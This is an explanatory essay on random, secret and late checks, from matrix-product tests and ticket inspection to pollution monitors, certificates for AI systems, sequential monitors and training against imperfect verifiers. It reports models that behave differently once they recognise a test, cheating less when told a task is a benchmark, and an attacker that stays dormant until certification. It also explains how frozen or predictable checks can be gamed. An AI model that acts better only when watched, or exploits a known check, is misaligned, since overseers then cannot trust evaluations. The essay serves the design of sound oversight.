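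These methods assume that the source sees only the published estimates. Woodruff and Zhou report that if the source can also read the algorithm's memory and random signs, and has unlimited computing power, no method can in general estimate the length using much less memory than the list itself. Random sampling doesn't depend on this secrecy. In Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's game, the source sees the entire sample after every step, and the guarantee still holds because the sampler has not yet tossed the coin for the next item.

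## Does it help to draw the check at random after the policy has committed itself?

An assessor, like the sampler of a stream, can wait until a policy or an output is final before drawing the check at random. The test Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking matrix multiplication shows how effective this can be.

### Checking a product without recomputing it

Suppose a contractor multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns a table C as the product. Repeating the work by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' test draws a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if the two agree. This takes about three million multiplications, a million for each of the products Br, A(Br) and Cr.

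A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. The test accepts exactly when Dr = 0. Some row of D has a nonzero entry in some column j. If the j-th entry of r is drawn last, the other entries have already fixed the rest of that row's sum, and the j-th determines whether the nonzero entry is added to it. At most one of the two choices brings the sum to zero, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/2. With 20 independent random columns, the chance that they all miss it is less than one in a million.

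This holds for any wrong answer that the contractor settled on before the draw. Suppose instead that the tables are two by two and the contractor knows r will be (1, 1). The correct product has rows (5, 3) and (2, 4), and the contractor returns (4, 4) and (2, 4). The error table D has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), so Dr = 0 and the wrong answer always passes, because with r = (1, 1) the test only compares row totals. A fresh draw would catch this error half the time, when r is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

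Using more columns doesn't help if the contractor knows them all. In the large example, 20 known columns impose 20 equations on each row of errors, which has 1,000 unknowns. A row can therefore be wrong in at least 980 independent directions without detection. The assessor would need 1,000 known columns to exclude every error, and checking them would take as much work as the original multiplication.

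The same applies to a check that a developer reuses in training. Suppose a model learns to multiply matrices and receives a reward whenever its output passes the test. If the developer draws 40 fresh columns for each output, the chance that even one of a million wrong outputs passes is below one in a million, whatever the model has learned from earlier rewards. Freezing the 40 columns saves almost no computation, and it lets the model earn the full reward for any learned behavior that keeps those 40 sums right.

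Freivalds' test is unusually powerful, however, because it catches any error at least half the time. Recomputing one randomly chosen entry of C would be just as fresh a check, but it would find a single wrong entry only one time in a million. Random unit tests have the same weakness when a program fails on very few inputs. If a developer picks a grader at random from several that share a blind spot, outputs in that blind spot pass whichever grader is picked.

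### Random, secret and late

A check can be "unpredictable" in three different ways. It is random if chance selects it, secret if the party being examined can't see it, and late if the assessor draws it after the policy or output is final.

If the assessor picks r by tossing coins but publishes it before the contractor starts work, the randomness gives no protection. Keeping r secret helps at first, but each verdict reveals something about it. Suppose the assessor draws one r, keeps it secret and uses it for every job. The contractor returns a table with a single wrong entry, in column 7. The test accepts this table exactly when the seventh entry of r is 0. If the table passes, the contractor can write anything in column 7 from then on. If it fails, the contractor tries column 8. On average, the contractor needs two tries to find a column that the test ignores.

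Waiting for the answer isn't enough by itself either, because an assessor who always applies the same r is as predictable as one who announced it beforehand. But a draw that is both random and late needs no secrecy. The assessor can toss the coins in front of the contractor, provided the contractor can no longer change the table. For a language model, this means fixing the parameters, or recording the output, before the draw. If the developer retrains the model because of the result, the next check needs a new draw.

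### Questions that hide nothing

In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser (1986) proved that coins tossed late can replace secret coins in a very wide class of tests. They studied conversations in which a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a weaker party, the *verifier*, that a statement is true. The verifier here asks questions and tosses coins, and is not a grader used in training. It should usually accept a true statement and reject a false one, whatever the prover does. Without the coins, a prover could predict every question and write out all the answers beforehand, so the conversation would achieve no more than an ordinary written proof.

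Suppose two machines each have 1,000 settings and print a different number at each setting. The prover claims that the machines have no numbers in common, when they might in fact print the same 1,000 numbers. With secret coins, the verifier tosses a coin to choose a machine, runs it at a random setting, shows the prover the number and asks which machine printed it. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. A prover who saw the coin would pass every time. (With so few settings the verifier could simply list all the numbers, but in realistic cases there are far too many.)

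With public coins, the verifier instead tests how many different numbers the two machines can print between them. They can print 2,000 if the claim is true and 1,000 if it is false. The verifier announces a random rule that sorts all possible numbers into 4,000 bins, then picks a bin at random. The prover has to name a machine and a setting that makes it print a number in that bin. This is possible about 39% of the time with 2,000 numbers and 22% of the time with 1,000. Over 200 rounds, the prover can succeed about 79 times if the claim is true but only about 44 times if it is false. The prover sees every coin toss but can't exploit this, because the machines were fixed before the verifier chose the rule and the bin.

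Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof with secret coins into one with public coins, with at most two extra rounds. In *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) explain that a verifier with secret coins can toss them all at the start but must keep them partly hidden until the last message, while one with public coins tosses new ones in each round and reveals them immediately. Random questions "which hide nothing" are therefore enough to test the prover.

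The conversion can make an honest prover's task much harder. In the secret version of the example, the prover only has to recognise where a number came from, whereas in the public version it has to search for a setting that hits a particular bin. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, point out that Goldwasser and Sipser's method increases the honest prover's running time by more than any fixed power of the problem's size. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, they also prove that no general method that treats the two parties' programs as black boxes can avoid such an increase. Secrecy is therefore still useful when honest parties don't have enough computing time to answer the public questions.

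### What it takes to deter a violation

Freivalds' test checks an answer before anyone uses it, so a failed test can stop a bad answer. Inspectors of a working system usually see only a sample of its actions, and they often discover a violation after the harm is done. If they draw the sample at random after the policy has committed itself, they still get a sound estimate of how often violations occur. To prevent violations they have not yet seen, they need a penalty that makes the risk unattractive.

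Suppose a violation brings a gain g. Inspectors examine a random share q of occasions, detect a violation on those occasions with probability d, and impose a penalty L. In the economic theory of crime that Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, offenders compare the gain with the expected penalty. Inspection deters them only if

qdL ≥ g.

If the gain g is 1, inspectors check q = 5% of cases, and they detect d = 90% of the offences they check, the penalty has to be at least 1/0.045, or 22.2 times the gain. If offenders also lose the gain when caught, 21.2 times is enough. If inspectors instead let offenders keep the gain but wrongly penalise 5% of the innocent cases they check, the minimum rises from 22.2 to 1/(0.05 × 0.85), or 23.5 times the gain, because honest behaviour also risks the penalty.

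In reinforcement learning, a developer can set the penalty as high as this condition requires. The detection rate d is harder to deal with because it averages over different kinds of violation. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and a monitor always detects nine of them and never detects the tenth. Its average detection rate is 90%, but no penalty deters the tenth kind, and a policy that learns to switch to it avoids detection entirely. Choosing at random which outputs to inspect makes q unpredictable, but it doesn't help with a detector whose errors stay fixed while the policy adapts.

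### Why an old violation rate does not carry over

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing. In an ordinary test the data come from nature, but in an *inspection game* the inspected party decides whether and how to violate the rules, and so influences what the inspector will see.

Avenhaus (2004) analyses a simple case, ticket inspection, in *Applications of Inspection Games*. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the transport company €1.50. Checks waste money if everyone pays, but nobody pays if there are no checks. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone when inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket. At a 5% inspection rate, the average fine for a trip without a ticket equals the fare. At a 2.5% rate of fare-dodging, the fines just cover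 the cost of the checks.

If the fare doubles to €6, dodging becomes more tempting, but in the new balance the share of dodgers stays at 2.5% and the inspection rate rises to 10%. Tsebelis (1989) describes this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* as a general feature of games in which neither side can settle on one predictable action. Changing one side's payoffs alters the other side's behaviour. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on old weather records, because the rain doesn't respond to the decision. Tsebelis calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

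Suppose that before any inspections, 10% of operators break a rule, and their gains from doing so are spread evenly between 0 and 2. An inspector then starts to examine 5% of cases, detects 90% of the violations in them, and imposes a penalty of 20 for each one detected. The expected penalty for a violation is 0.9, so operators who gain less than that stop, and the violation rate falls to 5.5%. An inspector who still assumed a rate of 10% would expect to catch 4.5 violations per 1,000 cases but would catch about 2.5, and might wrongly blame the detector.

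The opposite mistake, assuming that a violation rate measured under full inspection will hold under occasional inspection, is more dangerous. If the inspector examines every case, the expected penalty rises to 18 and all these operators obey. The measured violation rate is then zero, but it doesn't predict how they will behave when the inspector goes back to examining 5% of cases. A developer makes the same mistake by applying the failure rate from a test that scores every output to a system that is monitored only occasionally, if the policy can tell the two situations apart.

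In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors, although the city's figures were close to the inspection rate in the formula. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking tickets. The company had varied its checks, but these passengers could see the result of the draw before committing themselves.

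### Announcing the odds but not the draw

In the balanced ticket game, some passengers dodge the fare because they expect the company to stop checking if everyone pays. The company does better if it can publicly bind itself to check slightly more than 5% of passengers whatever happens, because passengers who know the odds then have no reason to dodge. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. It works only if the company keeps each draw hidden until passengers have committed to paying or dodging, so a published monitoring schedule doesn't work.

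A fixed number of inspections can also reveal the remaining draws, as von Stengel (2014) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in ten weeks, and the other party plans a single violation, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 20 if the inspector is there. Von Stengel's formula gives the best schedule: visit in the first week with probability 1/30, in the second with probability 1/29 if the visit is still unused, and so on. Even under this schedule, the other party can wait for the visit and violate the week after. The visit comes before the last week 30% of the time, so this plan succeeds 30% of the time without risk.

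The inspector can close this gap by deciding each week's visit with a new random draw that has a 10% chance of sending them. The average is still one visit in ten weeks, but a visit one week no longer makes the next week safe for a violation. The expected payoff from a violation in any week is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. But the inspector has to be able to pay for extra visits, since there is about a 7% chance of three or more in any ten weeks.

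Hidden random checks can work less well than announced ones when the penalty is small. Suppose police can watch ten miles of a 100-mile road, and drivers gain 1 for each mile on which they speed. If the fine is 20 and the police hide, the expected fine is 2 per mile and everyone obeys the limit on all 100 miles. If the fine is only 5, the expected fine is 0.5 and nobody obeys anywhere. The police would then do better to announce which ten miles they are watching, which would deter speeding there. Better still, they could announce a 50-mile stretch and hide within it. The chance of detection there is 20%, so the expected fine is 1 per mile and drivers gain nothing on average by speeding on any of the 50 miles.

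In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) uses the comparison with speeding to ask how much schools should reveal about an exam. Lazear recommends announcing exactly what the exam will cover if students find learning hard, because the small chance that any one topic will come up isn't enough to make them study everything. A vaguer standard works better for students who learn easily. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) apply similar reasoning to time, showing that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly chosen periods of intense surveillance. An inspector with too few resources to deter violations everywhere can thus deter them somewhere, but must leave the rest unprotected.

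### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

A field experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested how drivers adapt to police checks. The police had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol before. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, describe a 2010 pilot with 40 police stations and a main round in 2011 with 183 stations, which serve about 30 million people. In the main round, 123 stations ran checkpoints and the rest served as a comparison group, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

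Each police chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned police stations either to hold every checkpoint on the best road, on the same day of the week where possible, or to move among the three roads on random days. They also randomised the number of checkpoints per week, from one to three, and the length of the campaign, from one to three months. All checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m.

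Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Nearly all the improvement came from the rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. J-PAL reports smaller reductions of 29% and 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

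The number of drunk drivers caught is a poor guide to these results. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they checked more often, and the number also fell over the weeks. Accidents did not fall significantly, so the decline apparently came from drivers finding other routes, not from less drunk driving. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught held steady.

At the end of the campaign, police held one more checkpoint in each area, always on the second-best road. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas. They also caught 32% fewer where checkpoints had stayed on the best road, even though police had never checked the second road there before, so drivers had not simply moved to it. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers who met a checkpoint on the best road suspected that police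 were also watching the second, but soon tried the third and found it clear.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from randomness. The rotating checkpoints were harder to predict, but they also covered three roads instead of one, and no station tried a fixed schedule over all three. The data also don't show which accidents involved alcohol.

Banerjee and colleagues used their model to simulate the best use of 20 checkpoints per station. For drivers who had never seen such a campaign, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days, with eight on the main road and 12 on the other two, and reduced drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign in advance, but not the locations, raised the reduction to 72%. For drivers who already had accurate beliefs about how the police operate, the best campaign lasted only 20 days, held 90% of its checkpoints on the main road, and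 cut drunk driving by 97%. The other 10% were still necessary, because drivers who knew that the other roads were never checked would have switched to them at once.

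## What does a passed check say about the times that were not checked?

If inspectors choose moments at random and nobody can predict the choice, the moments they skip resemble the ones they check. Many checks follow a timetable instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from more than 1,200 monitoring sites to decide whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter (fine soot and dust in the air). Most sites draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and send to a laboratory. By EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $41,000 a year if it runs every day and $21,000 if it runs every sixth day. The agency therefore lets many sites run only every third or sixth day, and for years it published the dates in advance.

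Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to test whether the air was dirtier on days when pollution monitors were off. A NASA satellite passes over each morning and measures how much the particles in the air dim the sunlight, whether or not the monitor below is running. Zou compared the satellite's readings on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013, around 1,193 sites where a monitor ran every sixth day. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on the monitored one. The gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

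Few things other than the monitoring schedule could produce this pattern, since neither the weather nor the working week repeats every six days. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to avoid a monitor. It was absent around sites that measure every day and around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same calendar but have no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the dates when the monitor would have run and hardly changed on the others. Someone had therefore been holding pollution down on monitored days, while the level on unmonitored days was the normal one.

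The gap was larger when counties had more at stake. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. Counties that break the limits face costly restrictions, which local governments can try to avoid by, for example, warning residents of bad air and asking them to drive less. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. The gap also tended to be large in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and so have some choice about when to produce.

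If the gap is 1.6%, the true average for the year is about 1.3% higher than the monitored average, and if the gap is 7%, it is nearly 6% higher. More years of data would make the average for the monitored days more precise but would not reduce this error. Monitoring more often might help. Around sites that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did detect a gap around the sites that were far from any monitor running every day.

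### The Inspector General's figures

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined a later period, 2014 to 2020, using estimates of fine particles that combine satellite, weather and monitor data. Pollution was about 9% higher when sites on the three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily sites were off. The result for the six-day schedule was inconclusive. Both studies found dirtier air around some monitors when they were off, but on different schedules.

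The inspectors also examined sites individually and found that 151 of the 423 sites that ran intermittently at some point in the period had significantly worse air when they were off, compared with 22 of the 609 sites that ran every day. Counting the unmonitored days would move 31 of these 173 sites from meeting the national limit to exceeding it.

A public calendar cannot explain the gap at everyday sites, which have no scheduled days off. But these sites do stop for maintenance, and state and local agencies choose when. An agency generally has to report only 75% of its scheduled samples, so it could plan maintenance for a day when it expects bad air. The inspectors found no case of this and caution that their figures do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. Some sites had cleaner air when they were off. A gap could also have an innocent cause, such as monitors breaking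 down more often in weather that traps pollution.

A polluter can also manipulate a continuous monitor's readings if it sees them quickly. Texas gave one company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news report that the inspectors cite, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the measured level.

The EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to compare sites regularly with other pollution data. Restricting access doesn't make the schedule random, so anyone who learns one date in the six-day cycle can still work out the others. The regular comparisons help more because they supply evidence about the days when the monitor is off.

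### What can happen after a certificate

An air monitor samples again every few days, whereas many safety assessments end permanently once a system passes. Singh proves that passing such an assessment can guarantee little. In Singh's model, an assessor observes a series of trials, each of which may contain a harmful event, and may at some point certify the system. Afterwards the system runs without inspection, and nobody can withdraw the certificate. The assessor may choose each test based on earlier results and may use secret random draws. An attacker can make the system misbehave at any time and can see when the assessor issues the certificate.

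The attacker does nothing until the assessor issues the certificate, and no test can stop this. Suppose the attacked system runs alongside an identical system with no attacker, with the same random draws used for both systems and both assessments. The two produce exactly the same observations until the certificate is issued, so the assessor certifies both at the same moment or neither. A test that certifies the harmless system 95% of the time must therefore also certify the attacked one 95% of the time.

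Let p be the probability of a harmful event in each trial without an attack and v the probability during one. Let γ be the largest acceptable probability that the assessor refuses a harmless system, and H the number of trials after the assessment. Each of these trials adds v − p events on average, provided the assessor issued a certificate, which happens with probability at least 1 − γ. Therefore

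average number of extra events ≥ H(v − p)(1 − γ).

Singh applies this to a simulation in which robots plan their movements together. An event occurs when the planned movements bring two robots closer than a set distance, which happens in 22.5% of ordinary trials. With H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and γ = 0.05, the attacker causes about 26 extra events (40 × 0.675 × 0.95), on top of the nine or so that the same certified trials would contain without an attack.

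The test affects this result only through γ. An assessor who refuses half of all harmless systems reduces the extra events to 13.5, because fewer systems get to run. A more precise test doesn't help. An assessor would need almost 23,000 trials on average to tell an event rate of 45% from one of 46% with the error rates in Singh's example. Even then, an attacker who waited could cause as many extra events afterwards.

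The theorem requires the dormant system to look normal in everything the assessor observes. It might not apply if the assessor can examine a model's internal workings and the dormant behaviour leaves a trace there. The attacker must also know when the assessment is over, but keeping this secret may be difficult. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model received only unreliable hints about whether a certificate existed. On average, it estimated the probability that it was past certification at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

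### Why the test's own guarantee still holds

The score in Singh's test starts at 1. A trial without an event multiplies the score by 0.775/0.12, or about 6.5, and a trial with one multiplies it by 0.225/0.88, or about 0.26. The assessor issues the certificate when the score reaches 160. Three trials without an event bring the score to 269, which is enough for the certificate.

The guarantee is that a system whose event rate is at least 88% in every trial of the assessment, whatever happened in earlier trials, has at most a 1 in 160 chance of ever receiving a certificate. An attacker who waits doesn't contradict this, because the event rate during the assessment is only 22.5%. The test correctly excludes a very high rate during the assessment, but its result doesn't apply to later trials.

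Even during the assessment, a certificate does not rule out frequent events. With these settings, a system with a steady event rate of up to 58% will almost certainly earn one if the assessment runs long enough. Singh uses the 88% limit to study how such tests behave, not as a proposed safety standard.

### Continued observation with the power to revoke

The attacker relies on the inspections ending, so the remedy is to keep observing the system and stop it if harmful events become too frequent. (Occasional random inspections may also deter a policy that responds to penalties.) But a monitor that tests after every trial has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it repeated an ordinary 5% test indefinitely, it would almost certainly stop a system whose event rate was exactly at the permitted level.

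A betting scheme can avoid this. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth of 1 and, before each trial, bets that an event will occur. The odds would be fair if the event rate were p₀, the highest rate that counts as normal. As long as the true rate never exceeds p₀, the bets are fair or unfavourable to the gambler. The gambler's wealth is then a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value.

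By *Ville's inequality*, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. Because no bet is favourable, the gambler's average final wealth can't exceed 1. The gambler can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time, since a higher probability would make the average greater than 20 × 0.05 = 1.

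A monitor can therefore calculate the gambler's wealth after every trial and stop the system when the wealth reaches 20. The probability of wrongly stopping a harmless system is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The trials don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of an event in the next trial never rises above p₀, whatever happened in earlier trials. The same inequality, with the high and low rates swapped, gives the 1 in 160 limit for the certificate.

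### A monitor for more than one kind of attack

To calculate the odds, the monitor needs an alternative rate r, the event rate the gambler expects. An event multiplies the gambler's wealth by r/p₀, and a trial without an event multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀). With p₀ = 0.225 and r = 0.88, these factors are 3.9 and 0.15. Three events in a row bring the wealth to 60 and trigger an alarm, so this monitor quickly catches an attack that causes events in nine out of ten trials.

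The same monitor can miss an attack with an event rate of 50%, more than twice the normal rate. One trial with an event and one without together multiply the wealth by 3.9 × 0.15, or about 0.6, so the wealth tends to shrink as the attack continues. By Singh's formulas, there is at least a 44% chance that this attack never causes an alarm. On average, it causes at least 12 extra events per 100 trials, however long the system runs. An attacker who adjusts to the monitor can cause 35 extra events in 100 trials.

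A *mixture monitor* divides the initial stake equally among H gamblers, each of whom expects a different rate between p₀ and 1. Their combined wealth is still a supermartingale, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. With H = 100, each gambler starts with 0.01 and can trigger the alarm alone by multiplying this by 2,000. If half the trials contain events, the gambler who expects about 50% gains roughly 20% per trial and triggers the alarm after about 42 trials. The monitor then stops the system, which has had about 12 more events than it would at the normal rate.

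A lower event rate takes longer to detect but also does less harm per trial. Suppose the observed rate after t trials is d above p₀. The gambler whose expectation is closest to the observed rate has then multiplied their stake by at least about exp(2d²t). If there has been no alarm, this factor must be below H/α, so

d·t < √(t·ln(H/α)/2), approximately.

The left side is the number of extra events. With small corrections for the spacing between the gamblers and for the event that triggers the alarm, Singh proves a limit of 21.6 extra events for H = 100. For H = 10,000, the same formula gives 257, or 2.6% of the trials. In the robot example, the actual worst case is 13.7 extra events in 100 trials, and Singh's figures imply 19.8 in 200. Doubling the number of trials therefore multiplies the worst case by about √2, whereas with the single-rate monitor it would double.

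The limit holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see the gamblers' current wealth. But the monitor only counts events, so someone has to observe every event correctly. The limit applies only to events in excess of the rate p₀, so if the normal rate is 10% and the monitor allows 22.5%, an attacker can add 12.5 events per 100 trials without exceeding the limit. And because an alarm comes only after harmful events, it can't prevent a single irreversible disaster.

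In Singh's tests with a simulated software agent, the mixture monitor reduced the average number of security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's current value. The single-rate monitor reduced it to 4.7. Neither monitor stopped any of the 48 unattacked runs. But the mixture monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs, and on average only about 12 of the 24 tasks took place, so part of the reduction came from the agent doing fewer tasks.

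### When a language model recognises a test

A language model can behave differently after an assessment without an outside attacker, because it may be able to distinguish tests from real use by itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the best version of each classifier correctly identified which was the test more than 70% of the time. The models' activations therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, though this doesn't prove that the models use it.

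Developers also count how often models say that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more often than its predecessors, according to its system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's safety tests. Such counts can miss cases because models do not always put this awareness into words, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 notes. Chinese models seem to be following the same course. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

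Anthropic examines newer models' internal activations for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

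These percentages don't measure the error in a test result, which also depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test items, fails on a share a of those, and fails on a share b of the others. If the items are otherwise alike and the model never mistakes real use for a test, the test understates the real failure rate by w(b − a). If the model recognises every test but behaves no differently, the error is zero. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests while giving little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

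Direct measurements of how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested have given conflicting results. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took only a couple of days and used one especially revealing change to the prompt.

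A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model may therefore recognise a test and still do badly because it misunderstands what the test measures.

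Data from real use can correct a misleading test, much as Zou's satellite readings corrected the monitors, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between test and real-use behaviour directly. The comparison works only if similar situations occur in real use and someone can judge what the model did in them. That is harder for rare and serious failures, which may not have happened yet. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an overall judgement of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

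## What happens when a language model is trained against an imperfect verifier?

During training, a verifier scores everything the model writes, so the model doesn't need to detect when it is being checked. Developers use this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, to teach language models mathematics and programming. The verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against unit tests, or be another language model acting as a judge. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps.

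1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail).
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

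If three of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.375. Each passing answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The algorithm uses only the verdicts, so it reinforces all passing answers equally, whether or not they are correct.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

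Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a share α of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share β of correct ones, and its errors are otherwise random. Let r be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer passes with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α, so

expected reward = α + J·r, where J = 1 − α − β.

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant α, which is the same for every answer, and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. With α = 20% and β = 30%, correct answers pass 70% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so J is 0.5. Correct answers still receive a higher reward on average, but the gap is half as large as with a perfect verifier.

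Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training in a simplified model:

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the verifier's errors affect only how long this takes. At J = 0.5 it takes roughly twice as many steps as with a faultless verifier. At J = 0, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so training favors neither. If J is negative, for example because wrong answers pass 60% of the time and correct ones 40%, training makes wrong answers more common until they replace the correct ones. Training also fails if p starts at 1, because the model then never writes a correct answer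 to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping verdicts at random while a small model learned to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But within a limited training run, the results also depended on which type of error was more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With a faultless verifier it scored 20.8.

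Random verifier errors do limited harm because each occurs independently and only correctness affects an answer's chance of passing. The model therefore can't find a style or trick that makes errors more likely.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Some models have learned well from very unreliable rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the model's accuracy on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without reversed rewards. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

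Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They reversed the test results of all answers in a randomly chosen share of groups, choosing new groups on each pass through the problems. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the score without reversals, although the confidence intervals allow for losses of a few points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

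Reversing the verdicts on individual answers did more damage. With 10% of these verdicts or of single test results reversed, the best scores were 3 to 5 points lower, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. The third step of the algorithm may explain why. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group makes them all pass, which gives no training signal. Reversing only one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.6, as if it were a rare success.

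The results with Qwen models may overstate how much error training can tolerate in general. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve greatly even when the rewards are completely random, but that Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models did not respond in the same way. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Spurious Rewards* suggests that training amplified the Qwen models' existing habit of writing out mathematics in the style of a Python program, which makes their answers more accurate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points instead to test problems in the models' earlier training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 55% of the problems in the test that Lv and colleagues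 used, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4%.

Random errors can also lower the model's final accuracy, because real training runs have a limited length. Many developers penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which can also keep it from reaching the accuracy it would have with a faultless verifier. In one study with a fixed training length and such a penalty, randomly reversing the verifier's verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and training set-up.

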